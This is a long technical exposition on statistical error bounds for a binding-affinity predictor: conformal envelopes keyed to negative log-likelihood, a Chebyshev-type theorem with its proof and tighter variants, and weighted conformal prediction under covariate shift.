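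With few labels, it is better to fit a curve and use ranks to scale it. A user could fit an exponential to 64 examples, then divide each error on 99 others by the curve's value at that example's NLL. Multiplying the curve by the 95th smallest of those 99 ratios gives 95% coverage overall. This uses all 99 points at every NLL, but if the curve has the wrong shape, coverage could be too low in some NLL bands and too high in others.

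Conformal coverage is also an average over calibration sets. A particular set might by chance contain too few large errors. With 99 points, the probability that the 95th smallest error gives less than 90% coverage is about 2.5%. Mirasierra and colleagues use the binomial distribution to get a guarantee for a particular calibration set. If more than 5% of new errors exceeded some limit, the probability that none of 59 independent calibration errors did so would be below 0.95^59, or 4.9%. The largest of 59 errors therefore gives at least 95% coverage with 95% confidence. With 99 points, the second largest error gives the same guarantee. Roth's version uses a simpler inequality but requires over 700 points, so the binomial calculation is preferable.

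The band with the highest NLLs has no upper edge, so an input whose NLL is far above every calibration NLL receives the same limit as the rest of the band. The band's coverage is an average over all its inputs, and such extreme inputs contribute little to that average. It is safer to give no limit for them.

### Measuring the violation rate

To measure the violation rate, one fixes the envelope and counts the errors that exceed it on labelled examples not used to fit it. This check is essential for a running maximum or a fitted exponential, and worthwhile for a conformal envelope too, because it can show that the new inputs are not exchangeable with the calibration set.

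Finding no violations doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate is δ, the probability of no violations among n independent examples is (1 − δ)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95% upper limit

δ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −log 0.05, which is 2.996. With 100 examples and no violations, the violation rate could still be as high as 3%, and lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 examples. If there are violations, the limit comes from the binomial distribution in the same way. Five violations in 100 examples give an estimate of 5% and an upper limit of 10.2%.

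These limits assume that the examples are independent. Complexes from one protein family often are not, because a predictor that errs on one may also err on the others. In the extreme case, either every complex in a family violates the envelope or none does, and the sample size is the number of families. Seven families without a violation would then give an upper limit of 35% on the share of families that violate it, even if they contained thousands of complexes.

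A very high flat envelope has no violations, so a low violation rate doesn't make an envelope useful. Roth gives a more extreme example, a method that ignores the data and returns every possible value with probability 95% and no value otherwise, which gives exactly 95% coverage in every group. One should therefore compare the envelope's average height with that of a flat limit that has the same violation rate. In the Gaussian example with two halves, the separate 95% limits of 1.96 and 5.88 average 3.92, while the flat limit is 4.93. Using the NLL lowers the average limit by about a fifth, and the limit for the low-NLL half by 60%.

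It also helps to report the violation rate for each band of NLL and each known population. GEMS's 8.84% would be much more informative with separate rates for the eight datasets.

### Why no method covers every input

An envelope that covers 95% of the inputs in a band can still cover some groups of those inputs badly. Suppose a chemist would select 2% of the complexes in a band because their predicted affinities are high. If half of these have errors above the envelope, they add only one percentage point to the band's violation rate, so the band can still meet its 95% target. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, warn of the same problem with binding affinities, where a method can have correct overall coverage and still underestimate the uncertainty for the most promising compounds.

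An example from Mirasierra and colleagues shows how uneven coverage can be. The input x is uniform between −2.5 and 2.5, and the prediction error is Gaussian with variance 7x² + 3. From 2,065 examples, they obtained a constant limit of 10.77, designed for at least 95% coverage overall. The exact 95% limit is 3.4 at x = 0 and 13.4 at either end. The constant limit is therefore about three times as high as necessary at x = 0, and 11.5% of errors exceed it at the ends.

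Without assumptions about the distribution, no method can give a useful limit that covers each input separately, so that the error at any given x is below the limit with 95% probability. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) shows that if a method has this property for every distribution, its intervals must have infinite expected length at almost every input whose exact value has zero probability. The intuition is that a calibration set almost never contains the exact input in question, so changing the labels in a tiny region around that input would almost certainly leave the calibration set the same. The method would then return the same limit, which would have to cover the changed labels too, however extreme they were.

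The result also applies to the NLL. If the NLL varies continuously, no method can guarantee 95% coverage at every exact NLL with finite limits and no further assumptions, so the conformal envelope uses bands. If the distribution of errors changes smoothly with the input, local estimates can approach the right coverage as the calibration set grows, but one cannot prove this smoothness from a finite calibration set.

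Barber and colleagues also consider a weaker goal, 95% coverage in every group that contains at least 10% of the inputs. A limit with 99.5% overall coverage achieves this trivially, because even if all the violations fell within one such group, they would make up at most 0.5/10, or 5%, of it. They prove that no method can do essentially better in expected interval length if the guarantee must hold for all such groups. The difficulty is that the groups are not specified in advance.

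Gibbs and colleagues therefore let the user choose the groups. Their method builds on *quantile regression*, which finds a limit t by minimizing an asymmetric loss. For 95% coverage, the loss is 0.95(e − t) for an error e above the limit and 0.05(t − e) for one below it. The best constant limit under this loss is the 95th percentile of the errors. They replace the constant with a sum of adjustable terms, one for each group containing the input, and include the new input in the regression with a trial value for its unknown error. They accept the trial value if it is no larger than the fitted limit. Because the regression treats the new input like the calibration examples, the resulting limit has at least 95% coverage in every chosen group.

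Unlike bands, these groups may overlap. For GEMS, they could include three bands of NLL, small and large ligands, and complexes with high predicted affinities. If errors vary continuously, coverage also can't far exceed the target in groups of reasonable size. With 9,999 calibration examples and 20 groups, a group that contains a tenth of the inputs has coverage between 95% and 97%. The limit is no longer a single curve φ(L(x)) because it depends on more than the NLL, but two complexes with equal NLLs can receive different limits when their errors differ.

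The method also works with continuous functions of the input in place of groups. Using a constant and e^(bL), with b fixed in advance, gives a curve of the same form as the exponential that Graber and colleagues fit, but with guaranteed overall coverage. Coverage also holds if inputs with high NLLs become more common in proportion to e^(bL). These guarantees depend on calibration data from the populations concerned, so adding a new protein family to the list of groups doesn't guarantee coverage for it if the calibration set contains no complexes from that family.

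## The Chebyshev bound, its proof and what it adds

Graber and colleagues use the monotone error envelope to prove a limit on GEMS's errors. Let σ² be the variance of L(x) under the training distribution and L_typ, as before, its mean. If the envelope φ has no exceptions, then for every margin α > 0

P(e(x) > φ(L_typ + α)) ≤ σ²/α²,

where x is a new input from the training distribution. With α = 10σ, for example, at most 1% of new complexes have errors above φ(L_typ + 10σ). Graber and colleagues present the theorem as an explanation of why likelihood can indicate how reliable GEMS is. The theorem is correct, but its proof uses almost nothing about likelihood.

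### The proof

The proof needs only Markov's inequality and the fact that φ never decreases.

1. The squared deviation (L(x) − L_typ)² is never negative and has mean σ². By Markov's inequality, it is at least α² with probability at most σ²/α². This is *Chebyshev's inequality*, which the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) derives in the same way.
2. If L(x) is greater than L_typ + α, the squared deviation is greater than α². So L(x) exceeds L_typ + α with probability at most σ²/α².
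3. If L(x) is at most L_typ + α, the envelope gives e(x) ≤ φ(L(x)). Because φ never decreases, φ(L(x)) ≤ φ(L_typ + α), and the error is within the limit.
4. An error above the limit can therefore occur only if L(x) exceeds L_typ + α, which has probability at most σ²/α².

Steps 3 and 4 work for any threshold t, not just L_typ + α. They show that

P(e(x) > φ(t)) ≤ P(L(x) > t).

Chebyshev's inequality is one way to bound the right-hand side when we know only the mean and variance of the NLL.

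The proof assumes only the envelope and a finite variance. Graber and colleagues also list the assumptions that the densities along the diffusion path are smooth and positive and that a quantity called the relative Fisher information stays bounded, but the proof uses neither. The theorem would therefore hold even if the density model were badly wrong.

### Score error, entropy and the typical NLL

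The two unused assumptions belong to a separate result about the size of L_typ. Writing −log q as −log p + log(p/q) and averaging over the training distribution gives

L_typ = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

The entropy H(p) depends only on the data, so a better density model can lower L_typ only by reducing the divergence KL(p‖q). In the one-dimensional example with Gaussian data of variance 1, the entropy is 1.419. If the network had learned the score for variance 4, the divergence would add 0.318, making L_typ 1.737.

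Graber and colleagues then bound the divergence by the error in the learned score. Let p_t and q_t be the true and learned densities at time t on the path to noise. The rate at which KL(p_t‖q_t) changes is the average, under p_t, of the product of two vectors: the error in the learned velocity and the gradient of log(p_t/q_t). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this rate is at most √(A_t I_t), where A_t is the mean squared velocity error and I_t, the *relative Fisher information*, is the mean squared length of the gradient. At the noisy end, both densities are taken to be the same Gaussian, so the divergence there is zero. Adding up the changes back to the clean data gives

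KL(p‖q) ≤ ½ √C √S,

where S is the squared score error, weighted and summed over the path, and C is an upper limit on the sum of I_t. For a fixed C, reducing S a hundredfold reduces the bound only tenfold.

The bound can also be far above the true divergence. Suppose the data are a round Gaussian in two dimensions and the learned velocity's only error is to rotate points around the centre. Rotation leaves the density unchanged, so the divergence is zero, yet S may be large. *Diffusion Models Observe Only Gradients* (2026) proves more generally that, for the random process that generates samples, only the part of the score error that is itself a gradient affects the final divergence. In its experiment, a bound based on that part had a Spearman correlation of 0.99 with the true divergence, whereas the correlation for the full score error was low.

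The limit C is necessary because L(x) comes from the probability-flow ODE. For random sampling, *The Effect of Stochasticity in Score-Based Diffusion Sampling* (2025) bounds the divergence by a multiple of the score error plus the initial mismatch, without such a limit. For the ODE, *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* obtains a bound by also controlling errors in the score's first and second derivatives. *Improving Flow Matching by Aligning Flow Divergence* (2026) also trains the velocity's divergence, which takes much less compute than matching these derivatives.

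GEMS's complexes raise a further problem because every atom type is a fixed vector. Clean complexes therefore occupy isolated points in the atom-type coordinates, and their distribution has no density in the full space. As *A Unified Kullback–Leibler Divergence Analysis of Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) notes, the divergence from such a distribution to any model with a density is infinite. The entropy is minus infinity, so the formula for L_typ becomes −∞ + ∞. Starting from slightly noisy complexes makes both terms finite, but the formula then describes those complexes instead of the clean ones. This doesn't affect the theorem, because the mean of −log q(x) over clean complexes can be finite even when the two terms are not.

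The one-dimensional example shows how little the theorem depends on the accuracy of the density. The correct NLL is 0.919 + x²/2, with a standard deviation of 0.707. The wrong NLL is 1.612 + x²/8, with a standard deviation of 0.177. The wrong NLL has a smaller spread, but it also rises a quarter as fast, so the envelope rises four times as steeply and the theorem gives the same limit on the error in both cases.

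### Tighter versions of the theorem

Chebyshev's inequality covers deviations in both directions, but only high NLLs matter here. *Cantelli's inequality* is the one-sided version. Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel (2022), in *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals*, give a short proof. Let Z = (L(x) − L_typ)/σ, which has mean 0 and variance 1, and let v = α/σ. Whenever Z is at least v, the quantity

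((1 + vZ) / (1 + v²))²

is at least 1. Its mean is (1 + v²)/(1 + v²)², or 1/(1 + v²). By Markov's inequality, Z is therefore at least v with probability at most 1/(1 + v²), and the theorem improves to

P(e(x) > φ(L_typ + α)) ≤ σ²/(σ² + α²).

No better bound is possible if we know only the mean and variance. In the worst case, the NLL takes only two values. For a 5% bound, 5% of inputs lie 4.36σ above the mean and the other 95% lie 0.23σ below it. Real NLLs are rarely distributed this way. Ion and colleagues show that if the distribution has a single peak, the bound falls to 4/9 of Cantelli's for margins as large as those used here. A histogram of NLLs shows whether a single peak is plausible.

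Suppose L_typ = 100, σ = 10 and the envelope is

φ(L) = 0.2 + 0.1 exp((L − 100)/20).

An input with a typical NLL has an error limit of 0.30. For 95% coverage, Chebyshev's inequality requires 1/v² = 0.05, so v = 4.47 and the NLL threshold is 144.7. At that threshold, the error limit is 0.2 + 0.1e^2.236, or 1.14. The table gives the margin, in units of σ, and the resulting error limit under different assumptions about the NLL.

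| Assumption about the NLL | 90% coverage | 95% coverage | 99% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance, Chebyshev | 3.16σ, 0.69 | 4.47σ, 1.14 | 10σ, 15.0 |
| Mean and variance, Cantelli | 3σ, 0.65 | 4.36σ, 1.08 | 9.95σ, 14.7 |
| Single peak | 1.86σ, 0.45 | 2.81σ, 0.61 | 6.59σ, 2.90 |
| Gaussian | 1.28σ, 0.39 | 1.645σ, 0.43 | 2.33σ, 0.52 |

Cantelli's inequality barely improves on Chebyshev's at high coverage. Knowing the shape of the distribution helps far more because it allows a smaller margin, and since the envelope is exponential, a moderately smaller margin gives a much smaller error limit. At 99% coverage, the limit is 0.52 if the NLL is known to be Gaussian and 14.7 if only its mean and variance are known.

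A real envelope also has a violation rate, δ. If an error exceeds φ(t), then either the NLL is above t, or it is at most t and the error exceeds φ(L(x)) too, because φ(L(x)) ≤ φ(t). The second case has probability at most δ, so

P(e(x) > φ(L_typ + α)) ≤ σ²/(σ² + α²) + δ.

With δ = 0.01, 95% coverage leaves a failure probability of 0.04 for the NLL, which raises the margin to 4.90σ and the limit to 1.36. With δ = 0.05 or more, the theorem can't guarantee 95% coverage at any margin. For GEMS, 8.84% of errors lay above the fitted curves. If that were the violation rate on the training distribution, 90% coverage would leave only 1.16% for the NLL, and the limit in this example would be 10.3 instead of 0.65.

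Adding the whole of δ is usually pessimistic, because most small violations of the envelope would stay below the 95% Cantelli limit. For an input with an NLL of 100, an error above 0.30 violates the envelope, but only an error above 1.08 exceeds the limit.

### How the NLL's spread grows with dimension

The NLL sums contributions from many coordinates, so its variance tends to grow with their number, d. For a correctly modelled standard Gaussian, the NLL is a constant plus half the squared distance of x from the origin. The squared distance has variance 2d, so the NLL has variance d/2. A Gaussian in 200 dimensions would therefore have a σ of 10, the value used in the worked example.

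A similar limit holds for every *log-concave* density, meaning one whose logarithm is concave, such as a Gaussian or exponential density. *Optimal Concentration of Information Content for Log-Concave Densities* (Fradelizi, Madiman and Wang, 2015) gives a short proof that the variance of −log p(x) is at most d. Independent exponential coordinates with variance 1 reach this limit, because their NLL is their sum. *Concentration of the information in data with log-concave distributions* (Bobkov and Madiman, 2010) had already proved that the variance is at most a constant times d, but Fradelizi and colleagues put the constant from that method at around 1,000. With d = 200, that constant would allow a σ of 447 instead of 14.1.

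Log-concavity also makes very high NLLs exponentially rare. If the density model is correct, Fradelizi and colleagues' bound is

P(L(x) ≥ L_typ + α) ≤ exp(−α) · (1 + α/d)^d.

For d = 200, the right-hand side is 5% at α = 36.6 and 1% at α = 46.0. With the same envelope, the 95% and 99% error limits are 0.82 and 1.20. The 99% limit is far below Cantelli's 14.7, even though it uses only the dimension and not the actual variance.

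This result probably doesn't apply to protein–ligand complexes. Under a log-concave density, the point halfway between two inputs is at least as likely as the less likely of the two, but averaging the atom positions of two different molecules usually gives something that isn't a molecule. According to *Dimensional behaviour of entropy and information* (2011), the NLL need not concentrate around its mean in general. *Concentration of information content for convex measures* (2015) extends the variance bound to a wider class that includes heavy-tailed densities. For this class, the bound exceeds d and grows without limit as the tails approach the heaviest the class allows.

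Mixing complexes of different sizes can increase σ much more than dimension does. Suppose half the complexes have 40 atoms and half have 60, and each free coordinate is an independent standard Gaussian in ångströms. The NLL has a standard deviation of 7.6 among the smaller complexes and 9.4 among the larger ones, but the two means differ by 85, so σ for all complexes together is 43. With coordinates in nanometres, the means differ by 53 in the opposite direction and σ is 28.

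For GEMS, it would therefore be better to use a separate typical NLL, variance and envelope for each size range. The proof holds unchanged within each range, and the spread then excludes most of the variation due to size alone.

The error limit depends as much on the slope of the envelope as on σ, so a large σ doesn't necessarily make the limit high. For the 200-dimensional Gaussian, Cantelli's 95% margin is 43.6. With a nearest-neighbour predictor, errors grow as e^(L/d), so this margin multiplies the limit by only e^(43.6/200), or 1.24. With a fixed window, errors grow as e^(L/2), and the factor is about 3 billion.

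### Estimating the mean and variance

The theorem treats L_typ and σ as known, but in practice they have to be estimated from a sample of new inputs from the training distribution. Graber and colleagues' validation complexes had slightly lower log-likelihoods than the training complexes, so an estimate of L_typ from the training complexes would be too low.

With m independent inputs, the sample mean has a standard error of σ/√m. For σ = 10 and 1,167 inputs, the size of Graber and colleagues' validation set, this is only 0.3. The variance is harder to estimate because it depends on rare, extreme NLLs. *Adaptive Neyman Allocation* (2023) proves that the mean squared error of the sample variance is at most κσ⁴/m, where κ is the *kurtosis*, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by σ⁴. With 1,167 inputs, the typical error is therefore at most about 5% of σ² for a Gaussian,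 which has κ = 3, and about 29% for a distribution with κ = 100.

The kurtosis can be far higher. Suppose the NLL normally has a standard deviation of 10, but one complex in 10,000 has an NLL 2,000 higher than usual. These rare complexes raise σ to 22 and the kurtosis to about 6,400. A sample of 1,167 contains none of them 89% of the time, so the user would usually estimate σ as about 10. Removing outliers first, as Graber and colleagues did before plotting their likelihoods, would have a similar effect. Underestimating σ does little harm here, because the rare complexes are only 0.01% of the total and the Chebyshev margin is generous. But the formal guarantee no longer holds when the estimate of σ is too small.

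A result by Saw and colleagues avoids this gap by using the sample mean and sample standard deviation directly. As Stellato, Van Parys and Goulart (2015), in *Multivariate Chebyshev Inequality with Estimated Mean and Variance*, present it, for N earlier values and one new value, the new value is at least λ sample standard deviations from the sample mean with probability at most

(1/(N + 1)) · ⌊(N + 1)(N² − 1 + Nλ²) / (N²λ²)⌋,

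where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The formula needs no assumption about the distribution, not even a finite variance. For 95% coverage, 100 values require λ = 4.50, compared with 4.47 when the mean and variance are known. With fewer than 19 values, no finite λ is enough. Estimation therefore adds little to the margin once the sample has about 100 inputs.

But anyone with 100 new NLLs can do much better by ranking them. If the inputs are exchangeable, another NLL is at most the 96th smallest of the 100 with probability at least 96/101, or about 95%. For a Gaussian NLL, the 96th smallest value is typically about 1.65σ above the mean. By Cantelli's inequality applied to the 100 values, it is never more than 4.34 sample standard deviations above the sample mean, so it is always below the threshold of 4.50. Setting t to this value in P(e(x) > φ(t)) ≤ P(L(x) > t) gives the same guarantee with a smaller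 margin. Chebyshev's inequality is therefore useful mainly to someone who has the mean and variance but not the individual NLLs. Ranking needs no affinity labels, so even thousands of NLLs would be easy to collect if enough structures are available.

### The theorem holds for any score

The proof does not require L(x) to be a negative log-likelihood. Like the envelope assumption, the theorem holds even for a random score with finite variance, but it then guarantees only that at most 5% of errors exceed the maximum error. It would also hold for the log-likelihood without the minus sign, which ranks the most typical complexes as the most suspicious.

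The theorem therefore can't explain why likelihood is a useful guide to GEMS's errors, because its usefulness depends on whether the envelope is tight. If the training distribution contained a family with misleadingly low NLLs, like the carbonic anhydrases, and GEMS predicted it badly, the envelope would have to be high even at low NLLs. The theorem would still hold, but its bound would be too high to be useful.

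The theorem also doesn't imply that unlikely inputs have large errors. Suppose a predictor were exactly right for every complex with an NLL above 120. The envelope in the worked example could still be valid, because an envelope limits errors only from above, and a user who rejected these complexes would discard the best predictions. Proving that unlikely inputs have large errors would require a lower limit on the error that rises with the NLL, and the exponential curves fitted to GEMS's errors don't provide one. Graber and colleagues acknowledge that complexes with unusually high NLLs fall outside the guarantee, so the theorem doesn't rule out large errors for them either.

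The 95% applies to the population of inputs as a whole, not to each input. Among 1,000 new complexes from the training distribution, the theorem allows an average of up to 50 errors above the limit. If the envelope has no exceptions, all of these errors occur on complexes with NLLs above the threshold. A complex above the threshold could therefore have a risk far higher than 5%, and in the worst case every such complex exceeds the limit. The guarantee does not cover complexes from a new protein family, because the mean and variance describe the training distribution.

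### A limit from the errors alone

Fitting an envelope requires labelled calibration examples, and a high percentile of the errors on those examples gives a 95% limit without a density model. Mirasierra and colleagues use the 51st largest of their 2,065 errors, which leaves a one-in-a-million risk that the limit covers less than 95% of new errors. The required number of examples depends on the coverage and the accepted risk, but not on the predictor's complexity or the input's dimension.

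The theorem's limit, φ(L_typ + α), is never lower than the true 95th percentile of the errors, because at most 5% of errors exceed it. To see how large the difference can be, we can assume the NLL in the worked example is Gaussian and each error is uniformly distributed between 0 and φ(L(x)). The table compares several limits with at least 95% coverage, assuming the quantities in the first column are known exactly.

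| Information used | 95% limit |
|---|---|
| Envelope, mean and variance of the NLL (Chebyshev) | 1.14 |
| Envelope, mean and variance of the NLL (Cantelli) | 1.08 |
| Mean squared error (Markov) | 0.82 |
| Mean and variance of the errors (Cantelli) | 0.58 |
| Envelope and 95th percentile of the NLL | 0.43 |
| 95th percentile of the errors | 0.32 |

The mean squared error alone gives a lower limit than the theorem does. Mirasierra and colleagues call limits based on Markov's inequality overly conservative in many situations, and here the theorem is even more conservative. It loses precision because Chebyshev's inequality overestimates how often high NLLs occur, and because the envelope treats every error as if it could be as large as the worst one at that NLL. Using the exact percentile of the NLL corrects only the first problem, which is why it gives 0.43 instead of 0.32.

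The percentile of the errors is therefore the better choice for a single guarantee about all new inputs. It is also simpler, because the guarantee doesn't depend on fitting an envelope correctly.

### Different limits for different inputs

Once we know the NLL of a particular input, the envelope gives the limit φ(L(x)), and we no longer need the theorem. In the worked example, the limit is 0.24 for a complex with an NLL of 80, 0.30 for one with an NLL of 100, and 0.47 for one with an NLL of 120. The theorem replaces all three with 1.08, so it discards the information that the density model provides.

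The percentile limit of 0.32 is also the same for every input. If the NLL is Gaussian, the envelope gives a lower limit than 0.32 for about 62% of inputs, those with NLLs below 103. In the example, no error exceeds its individual limit, whereas 5% of errors exceed the percentile limit. The other 38% of inputs get higher limits, which a chemist can use to identify affinities that may be worth measuring in the laboratory.

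Someone who needs errors below a certain size can also use the envelope to choose an NLL threshold. To guarantee errors of at most 0.30, they would accept only complexes with NLLs up to 100, which is half of them. Allowing errors up to 0.365 raises the threshold to 110 and the accepted share to 84%.

If the envelope is imperfect, violations may be concentrated among the accepted complexes. With δ = 0.01, the violation rate among them could reach 2% if the user accepts half of the complexes and 20% if the user accepts only the 5% with the lowest NLLs. A user who plans to accept only a small share should measure the violation rate on calibration complexes with similarly low NLLs.

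## Bounds when inputs come from a different distribution

The Chebyshev bound does not cover complexes from an unfamiliar protein family, where a chemist most needs a warning. Calibration examples from the training distribution can't be used to check whether the envelope holds for those complexes.

Let Q be the new distribution. As before, an error above φ(l) requires either an NLL above l or a violation of the envelope, so

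Q(e(x) > φ(l)) ≤ Q(L(x) > l) + Q(e(x) > φ(L(x))),

where Q(…) is a probability under the new distribution. We can estimate the first term without any affinities. If 30 of 200 complexes from a new family have NLLs above 120, the term is about 15%, with a 95% upper limit of about 20%. The second term is the envelope's violation rate in the new family, and estimating it requires affinities. If it is 1%, the bound is 16%. If it is 60%, the bound is 75%, and the 200 NLLs are the same in both cases. For a family like the carbonic anhydrases, whose NLLs are misleadingly low, the first term could be close to zero while most errors exceed the envelope.

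No calculation can avoid this problem without further assumptions. Suppose the affinities in the new family were all five units higher. Every structure, NLL and calibration error would stay the same, so any method that uses only these would return the same bound. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) makes the same point about error bounds in general.

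### Limits on how far the distribution can shift

The usual assumption is *covariate shift*, where the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of the label for a given input does not. This is plausible for binding, since the physics is the same in every protein family. The assumption can still fail if laboratories measure affinity differently or if the input omits something that affects binding, such as acidity.

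Let r(x) be the density of the new inputs and w(x) = r(x)/p(x) the *density ratio*. If w(x) is at most W everywhere, every event is at most W times as likely under the new distribution as under the training distribution, so an envelope with violation rate δ on the training distribution has a violation rate of at most Wδ on the new one. With W = 10 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 10%. Lowering it to 5% requires δ = 0.005, which takes about 600 calibration examples without a violation.

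Two other measures of the shift also bound the violation rate. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the rate is at most K√δ, where K² is the mean of w(x)² under the training distribution. It is also at most δ plus the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event.

The table compares the three limits for δ = 0.01 in two cases. In the first, all the new inputs come from one protein family that makes up a tenth of the training distribution. The second adapts an example from *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026). The training inputs and 95% of the new inputs are spread evenly over a cube of side 1, and the other 5% of the new inputs fall in a corner cube of side 0.1.

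| Measure of the shift | Limit on the violation rate | One familiar family | 5% in a corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio, W | Wδ | 10% | 51% |
| Root-mean-square density ratio, K | K√δ | 32% | 19% |
| Total variation distance, TV | δ + TV | 91% | 6% |

For the single family, the largest ratio gives the best limit, because the family is ten times as common as before but none of its complexes is new. In the corner example, the total variation distance is better, because only a few inputs have moved. None of the three helps with a family absent from the training distribution, because W and K are then infinite and the total variation distance is 1.

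In high dimensions, W can be very large even for a mild shift. Suppose the training inputs follow a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions and the new inputs follow a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.9 in every coordinate. Then W, the largest density ratio, is (1/0.9)^100, or about 38,000, so the bound Wδ is useless. K² is only 6.3, which limits the violation rate to 25%.

### Weighted conformal prediction

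If we know the density ratio w(x), we can recalculate the error limit with it instead of correcting the old violation rate. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each calibration error in proportion to w(x) at its input. They treat the new input's unknown error as infinite and weight it the same way. The limit is the smallest calibration error at which the cumulative weight reaches the target share of the total.

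Suppose the calibration errors are 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9 and the target coverage is 80%. Without weights, the limit is the eighth smallest error, 0.8. Suppose inputs like those with the two largest errors are more common in the new distribution, so these two have weight 3 and the other seven have weight 0.5. For a new input with weight 0.5, the total weight, including its own, is 10. Errors up to 0.8 have 65% of this weight and errors up to 0.9 have 95%, so the limit rises to 0.9. For a new input with weight 3, the total is 12.5, and all nine calibration errors have only 76% of it. This is below the 80% target, so the limit is infinite, which means the calibration set has too few examples like this input.

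The method works because, if we saw the ten examples without knowing which was the new one, the probability of each being the new one would be proportional to its weight. The new error is therefore at or below the limit with at least the target probability. This guarantee requires the true density ratio, and *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out that even then it holds only on average over calibration sets.

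Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft-wing sections, each with five input variables. They created a shifted test set by sampling some inputs more often than others, and repeated this over 5,000 random splits of the data. For a target of 90%, ordinary conformal limits covered 82.2% of the shifted test points on average. Weighting by the true density ratio raised coverage to 90.8%, and weighting by estimated ratios raised it to 91.0%.

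Coverage varied more between splits with weights than without, because a few examples with large weights dominate the calculation. A common approximation for the *effective sample size* is

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

where wᵢ is the weight of the i-th calibration example. The nine examples above are worth about 4.6 unweighted ones. For a large calibration set of m examples, the effective size is about m/K². With 1,000 examples, it is about 160 for the 100-dimensional Gaussian with the smaller spread. If the new Gaussian instead kept its spread but moved by 0.3 standard deviations in every coordinate, K² would be e⁹, or about 8,100, and 1,000 examples would be worth less than one.

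Pournaderi (2026) proves in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* that, apart from trivial cases, the error in the weighted distribution of calibration errors shrinks in proportion to 1/√m if and only if K is finite. The right measure here is therefore K rather than the largest ratio. If K is infinite, the error can shrink as slowly as m^(−1/3) for one class of heavy-tailed ratios. At that rate, making the error ten times smaller would take 1,000 times as many examples instead of 100.

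The new distribution must also be fixed independently of the calibration data. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) describes how this condition fails when earlier results determine which inputs come next, as when a chemist uses measured affinities to decide which ligands to try. The simple weights are then wrong, and the method needs weights that account for how the inputs were selected.

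### Errors in the estimated weights

In practice the density ratio is unknown. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate it by training a classifier to distinguish the new inputs from the calibration inputs, which requires only unlabelled inputs. If the classifier gives an input a probability c of being new, the input's weight is c/(1 − c), up to a constant that cancels. The wing-noise experiment was an easy test of this method, because it had only five variables and the true log-ratio was linear, the form that one of the two classifiers fits. The other classifier, a random forest, sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1 and therefore an infinite weight, so Tibshirani and colleagues restricted its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

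One could instead train a second density model on the new inputs and calculate w(x) from the difference between the two NLLs. However, the weight depends exponentially on that difference, so an error of 2 in the difference makes the weight wrong by a factor of 7.4. An error of 2 would be small for complexes with over 100 coordinates.

Incorrect weights still correspond to some distribution of inputs, and the limit has the target coverage for that distribution. *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (2026) uses this to bound the loss of coverage by the total variation distance between that distribution and Q, a result it attributes to Lei and Candès. If the true and estimated weights both average 1 under the training distribution, this distance is half their mean absolute difference under that distribution. A mean absolute error of 0.2 in the weights can therefore reduce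 coverage by up to 10 percentage points.

This distance is difficult to estimate. *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (2025) derives a lower limit on coverage from the error rate of a classifier used to detect flaws in the weights. If the classifier easily separates the two distributions, the guarantee is weak. An error rate near one half suggests a stronger guarantee, but a poor classifier would also have that error rate.

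Very large weights are hard to estimate because they belong to inputs that the calibration set barely contains. In the corner example, 1,000 calibration inputs include on average one in the corner, and this example has a weight of about 51, or 5% of the total. Wang and Goel limit such weights to a maximum B, including while they fit the density ratio. The coverage lost by clipping the true weights is at most

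1 − (mean of the clipped weights),

which they estimate from unlabelled inputs. With B = 10 in the corner example, the loss is at most 4.1 percentage points, so a target of 99.1% would ensure at least 95%. The corner example's own influence falls from 5% to about 1%. The correction costs wider limits, and it still depends on estimating the clipped weights well.

Gibbs and colleagues guarantee coverage for a class of density ratios at once, so they don't need to estimate a single shift. For very flexible classes, they can't guarantee the target coverage exactly, but they can estimate the coverage under any particular shift. In a simulation with one input variable, these estimates matched the observed coverage for two shifts.

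### A bound that depends on density

A different bound uses the density of each input directly, without calibration examples from the new distribution. Let ε be the predictor's mean loss on the training distribution. Assume covariate shift, and assume the new distribution has a density r(x) of at most M.

1. Under Q, the mean of loss × p(x) is the integral of (mean loss at x) × p(x) × r(x).
2. Since r(x) ≤ M, this is at most M times the integral of (mean loss at x) × p(x), which is Mε.
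3. By Markov's inequality, Q(loss × p(x) > t) ≤ Mε/t.

Outside that event, the loss is at most t/p(x), or t·e^(L(x)) if the density model is accurate. The result resembles the heuristic relation of Raonić and colleagues, but the probability is taken under the new distribution and the proof also holds for densities above 1.

For example, suppose inputs lie between 0 and 1, with ε = 0.0001, M = 1 and t = 0.01. The new inputs must then be uniform, because their density cannot exceed 1 on an interval of length 1. With probability at least 99%, the loss is at most 0.01/p(x), where p(x) is the training density. This bound is 0.01 where p(x) = 1, 0.1 where p(x) = 0.1, and 10 where p(x) = 0.001.

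The bound depends on the training density because the average loss can be small even when the loss is large in regions with few training inputs. Suppose only 1% of training inputs fall in the left half of the interval, so the density is 0.02 there and 1.98 in the right half. A predictor with a mean loss of 0.0001 could then have a loss of 0.5 on 1% of the new inputs, exactly what the bound allows, if all of that 1% lay in the left half. In the right half, the same mean loss would allow a loss of 0.5 on only 0.01% of the new inputs.

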